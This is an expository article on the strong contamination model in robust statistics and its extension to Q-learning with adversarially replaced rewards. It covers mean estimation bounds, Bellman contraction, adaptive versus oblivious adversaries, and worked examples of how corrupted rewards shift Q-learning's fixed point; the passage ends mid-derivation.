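# The strong contamination model and its extension to reinforcement learning with adversarially replaced rewards

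## What background is needed on averages and on learning from rewards?

The strong contamination model belongs to robust statistics, which studies how to reach accurate conclusions when part of the data is wrong. In this model, an adversary reads the whole data set and replaces a limited fraction of it with values of its choice. Statisticians set the model up for fixed data sets, where the basic problem is to estimate a mean. Researchers have since extended it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards that arrive over time. Here the adversary replaces some of the rewards. The extension centres on Q-learning, an algorithm that is a kind of running average, so both problems build on how an average behaves with uncorrupted data.

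### Averages and their errors

Suppose n numbers X₁, …, Xₙ are drawn independently from one distribution, so no draw carries information about any other. The mean μ is the expected value of a draw. The variance σ² is the expected squared distance of a draw from μ, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, measures the typical distance. The obvious estimate of μ is the sample average, (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n.

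The error of this average is the sum of the individual errors Xᵢ − μ, divided by n. When we square that sum and take its expected value, each of the n squared errors contributes σ², and each product of two different errors contributes zero because the errors are independent and have expected value zero. The total is nσ², and dividing by n² gives a mean-squared error of σ²/n, which Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) take as the classical starting point in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. The typical error is therefore σ/√n. With σ = 2, a hundred draws give a typical error of 0.2 and ten thousand draws give 0.02, so a hundred times as much data reduces the typical error by a factor of ten.

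Knowing the typical error guarantees little, since the error on a particular occasion may be much larger. A high-probability bound instead fixes a small failure probability δ and gives a number that the error exceeds with probability at most δ. For normally distributed data (the bell curve), one such number is σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n). In the example with σ = 2 and n = 100, this is about 0.65 for δ = 1% and 0.89 for δ = 0.01%, so making δ a hundred times smaller increases the bound by only about 37%.

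That trade-off depends on how often extreme values occur, which is determined by the tails of the distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution produces them fairly often, and the usual assumption is only that its variance is finite. Chebyshev's inequality then still bounds the error of the sample average by σ/√(nδ). In the same example, the bound is 2 for δ = 1% and 20 for δ = 0.01%. Lugosi and Mendelson note that this is essentially the best possible bound for the sample average when the variance is only known to be finite.

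For example, suppose a draw equals 100 with probability 0.0004 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.04 and its standard deviation is about 2, as before. Even without tampering, about 4% of samples of size 100 contain at least one draw equal to 100, which raises the average to 1 or more. For bell-curve data with the same σ, an error that large would occur less than twice in a million samples.

The gap between the two bounds matters a lot for a learning algorithm because many estimates must be right at once. Suppose the algorithm keeps 100 estimates, revises each 10,000 times, and must get all million results right with probability 99%. The simplest way to guarantee this is to limit each result's failure probability to δ = 10⁻⁸, which is 1% divided by a million, because the chance that any fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. At this δ, the bell-curve bound is about 6 times σ/√n, while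 Chebyshev's is 10,000 times σ/√n.

Other estimators do better than the plain average. One is the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, with the number of blocks matched to δ, its error is at most σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with finite variance. The constant is larger than for the bell curve, but the dependence on δ is again logarithmic.

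### Decisions, Q* and the Bellman operator

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, and the learner picks an action a. This produces a random reward r with mean R(s,a), and the world moves to a random next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The theory here assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

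A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. The Q-function of a policy gives, for each pair (s,a), the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-function of the best policy. A learner that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q*(s,a) in each state. Discounting also keeps totals finite, because if every reward is at most r̄ in size, the discounted total is at most r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1−γ) in size. The factor 1/(1−γ), often called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

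Q* satisfies a consistency condition: the value of an action equals its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. The Bellman operator T turns the condition into a procedure. It takes any table of values Q, right or wrong, and returns a new one:

(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Q* is the table that T leaves unchanged, its fixed point.

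Consider a world with two states, Low and High, and two actions, stay and switch. Staying in Low pays 1, staying in High pays 3, and switching pays nothing but moves the learner to the other state. Let γ = 0.5. Staying in High for ever is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, so switching from Low is worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. Staying in Low for one step and then switching is worth only 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Starting from a table of zeros, repeated application of T gives:

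| Applications of T | Low, stay | Low, switch | High, stay | High, switch | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.125 | 2.625 | 5.625 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Q* | 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |

After one application, staying in Low looks better than leaving it. The value of High needs two more rounds to work its way back and reverse the ranking. Meanwhile the largest error halves every time, and the reason is general. Apply T to two different tables and subtract the results. The rewards R(s,a) cancel. What remains is γ times an average of differences between maxima, and two maxima can never differ by more than the largest difference between the entries over which they range. So

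‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞,

where ‖·‖∞ denotes the largest absolute entry. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. Setting Q₂ = Q* shows that k applications multiply the initial error by at most γᵏ. The inequality also rules out a second fixed point, since the distance between two of them would have to be no more than γ times itself. Convergence slows as γ approaches 1: cutting the error a hundredfold takes 7 applications at γ = 0.5 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

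### Q-learning

Applying T requires the mean rewards and the transition probabilities, and a learner usually has neither. It has observations: in state s it took action a, received r and landed in s′. Q-learning, an algorithm due to Watkins and Dayan, uses each observation to adjust one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the target. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the target, and the old estimate has weight 1 − α. Suppose the entry for switching from Low is 2.25, the best entry in High is 5.25, and α = 0.1. The learner switches and, because rewards are now noisy, receives 0.4 instead of the mean 0. The target is 0.4 + 0.5 × 5.25 = 3.025, and the entry changes to 0.9 × 2.25 + 0.1 × 3.025 ≈ 2.33.

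If γ = 0 and the step size at the n-th visit is 1/n, the entry is exactly the sample average of the rewards received so far. With a constant step size α, it is a weighted average in which the weights on older observations shrink geometrically. If γ > 0, the target also includes the learner's current estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the learner update at every step instead of waiting for the total reward. However, an error in one entry also passes into the entries of every pair that leads to it, scaled down by γ.

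The two standard assumptions about how the learner gets its observations are synchronous and asynchronous sampling. Under synchronous sampling, the learner receives a fresh reward and next state for every state-action pair in each round, and updates the whole table at once. This requires a simulator, or "generative model", that can start from any pair on request. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that such access removes the need to explore and isolates the statistical difficulty. Under asynchronous sampling, the learner follows a path through the environment, sees one state-action pair per step, and updates only that pair's entry.

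On a single path, some state-action pairs occur more often than others. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, measure the worst case by the minimum visitation probability λ_min, the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. If λ_min is 1%, ten thousand steps yield about a hundred observations of that pair. λ_min is at most one divided by the number of pairs. Successive observations on a path are also dependent, since each state influences the next. The mixing time is the number of steps the process takes to become nearly independent of where it started.

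### Why it converges, and how fast

Q-learning is an instance of stochastic approximation, a general method for finding a fixed point from noisy evaluations of a map. In the synchronous case, the target equals (TQ)(s,a) plus two errors. One is the difference between the reward and its mean, and the other is γ times the difference between the sampled next state's value and its expectation. Both errors have expected value zero given everything that happened earlier. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, write each step as a noiseless update plus "effective noise". The noiseless update moves the table a fraction α of the way from Q to TQ, which brings it closer to Q* because T is a contraction. The noise has no consistent direction, so its effects largely cancel over many steps, as the errors in a sample average do. Larger steps make faster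 progress but add more noise, with variance at each step proportional to α². With a constant α, the effect of the starting point shrinks geometrically, but a mean-squared error proportional to α remains. The classical conditions for convergence to Q* itself are that the step sizes sum to infinity, so the table can move as far as necessary, and that their squares have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise.

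With clean data, the error is of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, where T is now the number of rounds. The step size α = log T/((1−γ)T), used by Maity and Mitra (2024) in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, shows why. Each round multiplies the existing error by about 1 − α(1−γ) = 1 − (log T)/T. Over T rounds, these factors multiply to at most 1/T, so the starting error becomes negligible. The noise enters with weights α, α(1−α), α(1−α)², …, whose squares sum to at most α. The accumulated noise is therefore about √α times the size of a single noise term, and √α is of order 1/√T. The horizon contributes three factors: 1/√(1−γ) through √α, 1/(1−γ) through the size of the values, and another 1/(1−γ) because bootstrapping feeds errors back into the table. Together they give the paper's bound for the case without corruption, r̄/((1−γ)^{5/2}√T).

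The exponent on the horizon can be lowered slightly. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that about 1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²) synchronous rounds suffice, with high probability, for every entry to be within ξ of Q*. They also built an example with four states and two actions in which ordinary Q-learning needs that many. It needs them because the maximum in the target tends to select whichever entry noise has pushed upwards, so the learner overestimates. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan need only 1/(1−γ)³ in place of 1/(1−γ)⁴. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the number of rounds Q-learning needs by ten thousand, and the requirement for these other methods by a thousand.

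For a single path, Li and colleagues show that the learner needs, up to logarithmic factors, 1/(λ_min(1−γ)⁴ξ²) steps to reach error ξ, plus a term proportional to the mixing time that hardly depends on ξ. The error still shrinks as 1/√T, but the learner takes longer to reach that rate when some pairs are rarely visited or mixing is slow. These results assume that the policy collecting the data is fixed. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, let the policy change as the learner's estimates change, and the learner still needs on the order of 1/ξ² samples for an expected error of ξ.

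Most of this theory makes strong assumptions about the rewards. Li and colleagues treat them as fixed numbers between 0 and 1, so the next state is the only source of noise. Maity and Mitra point out in their 2026 paper that the classical results assume either fixed or light-tailed rewards. Their own analysis requires only that the rewards have bounded means and variances, so an uncorrupted reward may lie very far from its mean.

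## What does the strong contamination model assume?

The strong contamination model is a game with a fixed order of moves. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define it for a corruption fraction ε between 0 and 1/2:

1. The algorithm names a sample size n.
2. Nature draws n clean samples independently from an unknown distribution P, which belongs to some known family.
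3. The adversary inspects all n samples, removes up to εn of them and puts values of its choice in their place.
4. The algorithm receives the resulting n values, with no sign of which are false, and produces its estimate.

Li and Neykov specify in *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* that the adversary knows the true distribution and the algorithm as well as the data, so it can tailor its attack to the algorithm. If the algorithm takes a plain average, one enormous value ruins the result. If the algorithm first discards everything outside some range, the adversary puts its false values just inside that range. A guarantee in this model must hold against every corruption the adversary is allowed to make.

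The algorithm normally knows ε as well. Kamath (2025) remarks in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that knowing ε rarely makes much difference, except in some cases, such as when the spread of the clean data is also unknown.

### What stays fixed

The samples in step 2 are independent draws from P. This assumption connects the data to P, and it is why an average of n clean samples is typically off by only σ/√n. The values left after the attack are no longer an independent sample from P, because the adversary chose which ones to leave. If it removes the lowest values, the remaining values are too high on average, even though each is genuine. Kamath describes one way around this, which is to show that with high probability every sufficiently large subset of the clean sample has an average near the true mean.

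The only limit on the adversary is the budget, which caps the number of false values. These values can be of any size and appear anywhere in the data set, so without the cap the adversary could produce a data set unrelated to P. The cap applies to every run, whereas some weaker models limit the number of false values only on average.

The fraction ε must be below 1/2 because an adversary who can replace half the data can make two different distributions indistinguishable. Suppose the algorithm has to decide whether the mean is 5 or 105. If it is 5, the adversary replaces a randomly chosen half of the sample with draws from the distribution centred on 105. If it is 105, the adversary does the reverse. Either way, the algorithm receives an even mixture of the two distributions and cannot determine which half is genuine, however much data it has.

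If P can be any distribution, even a small ε can make its mean impossible to estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which P puts probability ε on its mean and zero probability on every other single value. With clean data, the first value to occur twice is the mean. The adversary can remove every copy of that value, and the remaining data then contain no information about the mean. This is why step 2 mentions a known family. If the family has a cap on the variance, most of the other values cannot lie very far from the mean, so they still give a rough estimate of it.

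### Weaker adversaries, on ten numbers

The strong contamination model assumes an adaptive adversary, which sees the clean samples before it acts. Statisticians also use several models with an oblivious adversary, which chooses how to act before seeing the samples.

In Huber contamination, the adversary chooses a distribution H of false values, and each point is independently replaced with a draw from H with probability ε. The algorithm therefore receives independent draws from the mixture (1−ε)P + εH. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines a somewhat stronger oblivious adversary, who chooses εn positions and their false values before the sample is drawn. This adversary can coordinate the false values with one another, which independent draws from H do not allow.

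In total-variation contamination, the adversary replaces P with another distribution P′, and the algorithm draws from P′ instead. P′ must be within total-variation distance ε of P, so the adversary may move up to ε of the probability from some values to others.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the ten clean numbers are 3, 7, 5, 1, 6, 4, 9, 5, 2 and 8. They come from the uniform distribution on the whole numbers from 1 to 9, so the true mean is 5, and their average also happens to be 5. The algorithm rejects anything outside the range 1 to 9 and averages the rest, so an adversary who wants to raise the average will use nines.

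| Adversary | Its move | Data received | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3, 7, 5, 1, 6, 4, 9, 5, 2, 8 | 5.0 |
| Huber | Chooses "always 9"; the coin tosses hit the 7 and the 4 | 3, 9, 5, 1, 6, 9, 9, 5, 2, 8 | 5.7 |
| Oblivious, fixed positions | Commits beforehand to a 9 in the first two places | 9, 9, 5, 1, 6, 4, 9, 5, 2, 8 | 5.8 |
| Total variation | Turns every 1, and four out of five 2s, into a 9 | 3, 7, 5, 9, 6, 4, 9, 5, 9, 8 | 6.5 |
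| Strong | Sees the 1 and the 2, and replaces both with 9 | 3, 7, 5, 9, 6, 4, 9, 5, 9, 8 | 6.5 |

Each replacement lets the strong adversary raise the average in two ways, by adding a high value and by deleting a low one. Huber's adversary cannot target low values for deletion. Every clean value keeps 80% of its original probability in the mixture, so ones and twos still appear and pull the average down. The number of false values is also random in Huber's model and, as Li and Neykov point out, only its expected value equals εn. In this example, the coin flips contaminate none of the ten points in about 11% of samples and four or more in about 12%.

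The total-variation adversary can delete values, so Diakonikolas and Kane class it as strictly stronger than Huber's. On these ten numbers it usually does as much harm as the strong adversary, but in one sample in five it leaves the 2 unchanged and the average is 5.8. However, it has to fix its rule in advance. The same rule would have changed all four ones in a sample that contained four, and nothing in a sample with no ones or twos. The strong adversary can always change the two lowest values, whatever they are. It can also choose its changes together to reach a particular total. For example, changing the 1 to a 9 and the 2 to a 4 makes the total exactly 60. A rule that treats each value separately cannot do this.

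For large samples, strong contamination includes the other contamination models as special cases, apart from chance variation in how many points they change. It is therefore the safe assumption when nobody knows how the data were corrupted.

### Where the model comes from

Huber introduced the mixture model in 1964 in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, which cites an earlier survey by Tukey (1960) of sampling from contaminated distributions. Huber looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance over all contaminating distributions H, and found a compromise between the sample mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of approximate validity for a statistical model.

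Hampel introduced the breakdown point, another of the field's basic notions, in 1968 and 1971. Davies and Gather's *The Breakdown Point* attributes the finite-sample version to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983). *Breakdown and Groups* formally defines this version as k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n data points that, when altered arbitrarily, can shift the estimate by an unlimited amount. For the ten numbers above, the average has a breakdown point of 1/10. The median, taken as the midpoint of the two middle values, has a breakdown point of 5/10, because five points must be altered to make at least one of those two values grow without bound.

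Many estimators do as well as the median by this measure. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) considered estimators that minimise the sum of a penalty on each data point's distance from the estimate. If the penalty is symmetric and its slope is bounded and never decreases, the breakdown point is 1/2. The median meets these conditions, with absolute distance as its penalty, but the average uses squared distance, whose slope is unbounded.

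The definition of the breakdown point already lets an adversary replace k arbitrary points, as the strong contamination model does, but the breakdown point measures only whether the error can become infinite. In the example, replacing the 1 and the 2 with nines moves the median from 5 to 6.5, which does not count as breakdown because 6.5 is finite. Later papers study how large the error is at a given ε.

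Learning theorists arrived at similar models while studying programs that learn to classify from labelled examples. In malicious noise, which Valiant proposed in 1985, examples are drawn one at a time, and each time there is a probability ε that the adversary may replace the example with any other. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. In nasty noise, introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the complete set of examples before choosing which ones to corrupt. Diakonikolas and Kane describe strong contamination as the counterpart of nasty noise for unlabelled data.

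The current interest in the strong model dates from 2016 and concerns data points with many coordinates. According to Kamath, every earlier method for estimating a mean from such contaminated data either had a running time that grew exponentially with the number of coordinates or had an error that grew polynomially with it. Huber had complained in 1997 that existing robust procedures could not handle even a regression with a 2,000 by 50 matrix. In 2016 Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, and independently Lai, Rao and Vempala, found fast algorithms that largely avoid both problems. Later work extended the results to more distributions of clean data. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives near-optimal fast algorithms for every distribution whose tails are no heavier than the bell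 curve's. A reward is a single number, so the model matters much more than these algorithms for work on corrupted rewards.

### Does it help the adversary to see the samples?

Adaptivity makes an adversary more powerful against some algorithms. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give the example of an algorithm that receives tosses of a fair coin and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses and ε = 1%. An oblivious adversary can make the coin slightly unfair, but the number of heads still varies by about 50 either way, so the chance of a "yes" stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and then change up to 100 tosses. It needs to change at most 50 to reach a multiple of 100, so it can always get a "yes".

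Blanc and colleagues trace the difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries to the order of two conditions. An algorithm is robust to an oblivious adversary if, for each permitted corruption, it succeeds on most samples. It is robust to an adaptive adversary if, on most samples, it succeeds against every permitted corruption. Each corruption may make the algorithm fail on only a few samples, but those samples can differ between corruptions, so an adversary who sees the sample can pick a corruption that makes the algorithm fail on it.

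Counting heads modulo 100 has no practical use, so the more important question is whether some other algorithm can do against the adaptive adversary what the original does against the oblivious one. The natural candidate collects a larger sample and, after the adversary has corrupted it, runs the original algorithm on a random part. With a million tosses, the adversary can still determine the total number of heads, but not the number in a random 10,000 of them, because the algorithm picks those after the corruption. The chance of a "yes" therefore returns to about 1%. Blanc and colleagues proved that this method works for every algorithm if the adversary may only add points. They also proved that statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, need no change.

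*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) extended the result to all the usual kinds of corruption. The oblivious counterpart of the strong adversary is the total-variation adversary. If the original algorithm uses n samples, the new one needs on the order of n⁴(ln k)²/τ⁴ samples. Here k is the number of different values the adversary may change a given point to, and τ is the largest allowed difference between the two algorithms' worst-case probabilities of any outcome.

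The proof must account for the fact that an adaptive adversary can do things that no single oblivious one can. With ε = 1/2 and fair coin tosses, it can turn the whole sample into heads or the whole sample into tails, whichever takes fewer changes. All the tosses then agree, though each is heads half the time. Independent draws from one distribution can't produce this pattern, but a random choice between two oblivious adversaries, one producing only heads and the other only tails, can. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to such a random mixture of oblivious attacks. At least one attack in the mixture must do at least as much harm as the average, so an algorithm that withstands every oblivious attack also withstands the adaptive one.

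This seems to conflict with a result of Canonne and colleagues, who proved that the adaptive adversary is strictly stronger in one standard problem. The data are vectors with d coordinates and bell-curve noise of variance 1 in each. The algorithm must decide whether the mean is zero or has length at least α. Up to logarithmic factors, an adaptive adversary forces it to use

max( √d/α², dε²/α⁴ )

samples. Against the oblivious adversary with fixed positions, the number is

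max( √d/α², dε³/α⁴, min( d^{2/3}ε^{2/3}/α^{8/3}, dε/α² ) ).

When d is very large compared with 1/α and 1/ε, the dominant terms are dε²/α⁴ for the adaptive adversary and dε³/α⁴ for the non-adaptive one. At ε = 1%, the adaptive adversary therefore requires about a hundred times as many samples.

The advantage appears in a simple version of the test, which adds up the vectors and checks whether the sum is unusually long. If the mean is zero, the sum of n clean vectors points in a random direction and has length about √(nd). An adversary that has seen the vectors can insert one of ordinary length √d that points along this sum, and the alignment adds about 2d√n to the squared length. If the adversary has not seen them, its vector is almost at right angles to the sum, and the corresponding term is typically about 2√(nd), smaller by a factor of √d. The advantage does not depend on deleting clean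 points, since Canonne and colleagues prove the same adaptive lower bound for an adversary that may only add points.

The two results are consistent because they count samples differently. Blanc and Valiant treat n and n⁴ as equivalent, because both are polynomial in n. The gap in mean testing is much smaller. For suitable parameters, n samples suffice against an oblivious adversary that adds points, while about n^{4/3} are necessary against an adaptive one. With n = 1,000, this means 10,000 samples, whereas n⁴ is 10¹². The theorem therefore shows that hiding the data from the adversary can never make an impossible problem possible on a finite domain, but its bound is far too loose to rule out a practical reduction in the number of samples needed.

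Some polynomial increase in sample size is unavoidable when the adversary is adaptive. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating the size of an unknown subset of m values, to within a constant factor, from uniform samples of the subset. Up to logarithmic factors, about √m samples are enough against an oblivious adversary that removes data, but about m are necessary against an adaptive one. For a million values, that means about a million samples rather than a thousand. With few samples, the evidence about the subset's size comes from repeated values, which an adaptive adversary can see and delete.

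The finite domain also matters. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a class of distributions over an infinite domain. An algorithm can learn this class when an oblivious adversary adds points, but no algorithm can learn it with any number of samples when the adversary is adaptive. Blanc and Valiant's bound contains the logarithm of k, which grows with the domain when the adversary can insert any value, so the bound is not finite here. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived.

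For estimating a mean, the task closest to learning from rewards, Canonne and colleagues report no such gap. The number of samples required is of the same order against both kinds of adversary. They also give evidence that the gap in mean testing disappears for algorithms that run in reasonable time, but they don't prove it, because their lower bound covers only a large but restricted class of fast algorithms.

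*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares malicious noise, where chance decides which points the adversary can corrupt, with nasty noise, where the adversary chooses them. With unlimited computing time the two hardly differ, since an exhaustive search over the possible classification rules brings the error down to the order of ε in both cases. For fast algorithms, nasty noise is essentially no harder if the learner must succeed on every distribution of examples, but the gap can be arbitrarily large if the distribution is known and fixed. For any factor r, there is a classification problem that a fast algorithm solves at some rate of malicious noise, while no fast algorithm gets even 51% of cases right with nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that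 are easy to compute and hard to invert).

By Blanc and Valiant's theorem, malicious noise is equivalent to Huber contamination and nasty noise to a total-variation shift, both of which are oblivious. The gap between malicious and nasty noise must therefore come from the deletion of chosen clean points, which accounted for the difference between the averages of 5.7 and 6.5 in the ten-number example. Blanc and colleagues also show that the gap is small for a learner whose output never changes when the same example is added twice with opposite labels. If such a learner tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, it can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below ε/2.

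## How does an adversary's replacement of data differ from zero-mean noise?

Zero-mean noise largely cancels in an average. The sum of n independent errors with standard deviation σ is typically about σ√n in size, so the average is off by about σ/√n. An adversary can instead give all its errors the same sign. If it replaces εn values and makes each one larger than the original by D, the sum grows by εnD and the average by εD, however large n is.

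With σ = 2, ε = 1% and D = 10, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

| n | False values | Typical sum of noise | Sum of false shifts | Noise in the average | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At n = 100, the noise is large enough to hide the shift of 0.1. The two are equal at n = 400, and at n = 1,000,000 the shift is fifty times the noise. More data also makes a statistician more confident in the wrong answer. The earlier 99% bound for bell-curve data is 0.65 at n = 100, much larger than the shift. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.065, and an interval extending that far on either side of the average misses the true mean about 96% of the time.

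The harm depends on the errors having the same direction. If a coin toss decided whether each false value was 10 above or 10 below the original, the errors would mostly cancel. With 10,000 false values among a million, they would typically add up to only about 1,000 in either direction, which shifts the average by 0.001. The harm also depends on the number of false values growing with the data. If the adversary could replace only 100 values regardless of n, the shift would fall from 0.1 at n = 10,000 to 0.001 at n = 1,000,000.

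### Large and small false values

As Kamath points out, if false values can be of any size, the adversary needs only one to shift the average by any amount. To shift the average of n values by Δ, it changes one value by nΔ. For example, it can shift the average of a million values by 1 by changing one of them by a million.

When the clean values all lie within about 10 of the mean, a value far outside that range is easy to notice. A careful adversary therefore uses many moderate values. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes how a fraction ε of the points, each slightly off in the same direction, can shift the average while no small group of them looks unusual. For data with many coordinates, discarding suspicious points one by one and averaging the rest typically gives a much larger error than the best methods.

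The false values do raise the variance. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* credits earlier work with the key insight that outliers which shift the average by ξ raise the variance by an amount of order ξ²/ε. This is because a fraction ε of the points must each move by about ξ/ε, and the squares of these moves average to ε(ξ/ε)² = ξ²/ε over the whole dataset. In the table above, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, so the variance rises from 4 to about 5. With ε = 10%, each false value must move by only 1 to produce the same shift, and the variance rises by less than 0.1. A given shift is therefore harder to detect from the variance when the adversary can replace more of the data. If the adversary limits the rise to σ², it can shift the average by about σ√ε, which is also the order of the unavoidable error when only the variance is bounded.

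Heavy tails make an adversary's changes harder to detect. The earlier distribution produces 100 with probability 0.0004 and 0 otherwise, so a sample of 10,000 contains four 100s on average. If a sample contains exactly four, the adversary can turn four zeros into 100s, which doubles the average from 0.04 to 0.08, or turn the four 100s into zeros, which reduces it to 0. Either attack changes 0.04% of the data. Clean samples contain eight or more 100s about 5% of the time and none about 2% of the time, so neither result would look remarkable. In a sample of a million, finding 100 in 800 places instead of the expected 400 would be suspicious only to someone who already knew the true probability.

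### The wrong fixed point

Q-learning inherits the weakness of the average because the reward enters its target directly. With clean rewards, the target equals (TQ)(s,a) plus errors with expected value zero. Under Huber contamination, if the false rewards for a pair have mean c(s,a), the mean of the rewards the learner receives is

R̃(s,a) = (1−ε) R(s,a) + ε c(s,a),

which differs from the true mean by ε(c(s,a) − R(s,a)). Maity's blog post *Why Vanilla Q-Learning Breaks Under Corrupted Rewards* separates this difference from the noise. In each update, the step size α multiplies the sum of the pull towards TQ, a noise term with expected value zero and the difference R̃ − R. The noise averages out over many updates, but R̃ − R has the same sign every time.

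In their 2024 paper, Maity and Mitra prove where this leads. If the step sizes meet the classical conditions, synchronous Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the fixed point Q̃ of the operator

(T̃Q)(s,a) = R̃(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′).

T̃ is the Bellman operator with R̃ in place of R. The theorem follows because the learner's data are exactly what it would receive, without corruption, in an environment with the same transitions but mean rewards R̃, and the ordinary convergence theorem applies to that environment. T̃ also contracts by the same factor γ as T, because the factor does not depend on the rewards. The estimates therefore converge just as they would with clean data, so their convergence is no evidence that they are correct. The theorem concerns Huber's adversary, but over many rounds the strong adversary can do at least as much harm.

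### A small ε and an unlimited error

The second theorem in the same paper shows that the distance between Q̃ and Q* can be arbitrarily large even when ε is small. The proof is an example with five states and two actions, L and R, in which only the choice in state 1 matters. In state 1, L gives a reward of d and R gives −d, for some d > 0. With probability p, L leads to state 2 and R leads to state 3. Both of these states give a reward of 1 per step, and the learner stays in them with probability p at each step. If the learner fails to reach state 2 or 3, or later leaves it, it moves to state 4 or 5, where it remains forever and receives nothing. Future rewards are worth γp/(1−γp) after either action, so L is better by 2d.

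The adversary attacks only state 1, where its false reward is −C for L and C for R. Maity and Mitra choose

C = ((2−ε)d + κ)/ε,

where κ is any positive number. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 1, this gives C = 2.99/0.01 = 299. If we also take γ = 0.8 and p = 0.625, then γp = 0.5 and the future is worth 1:

| In state 1 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (99% of rounds) | 1 | −1 |
| False reward (1% of rounds) | −299 | 299 |
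| Mean of the rewards received | −2 | 2 |
| Value of the future | 1 | 1 |
| Q* | 2 | 0 |
| Limit of Q-learning | −1 | 3 |

Both estimates are wrong by 3, and the learner now prefers R. In general the error is 2d + κ, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily large by increasing κ. For instance, an error of 1,002 requires κ = 1,000 and a false reward of 100,199.

The harm to the learner's decisions is more limited. A learner that chooses R receives −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 in true value, whether κ is 1 or 1,000. Any C above 99 reverses the ranking and causes this loss. The example also depends on ordinary Q-learning averaging its rewards. The median reward for each action in state 1 is still correct, and the repaired algorithms also replace the raw reward with a robust estimate.

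If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the adversary can choose the entire Q-table to which the learner converges. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied an attacker who falsifies every reward, always in the same way for the same state-action pair. They show that every Q-table is the fixed point for some table of rewards (they use costs instead of rewards, which changes only the signs). To produce a particular Q-table, a Huber adversary calculates how much each mean reward must change, then sets the false reward so that it differs from the true mean by 1/ε times that change, or a hundred times at ε = 1%. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, similarly prove that under Huber contamination an adversary can make TD(0), an algorithm that estimates the value of a fixed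 policy, converge to any value function.

### How errors in the rewards spread

The contraction property limits how far Q̃ can be from Q* for a given error in the mean rewards. Each table is the fixed point of its own operator, so

‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞ = ‖T̃Q̃ − TQ*‖∞ ≤ ‖T̃Q̃ − TQ̃‖∞ + ‖TQ̃ − TQ*‖∞.

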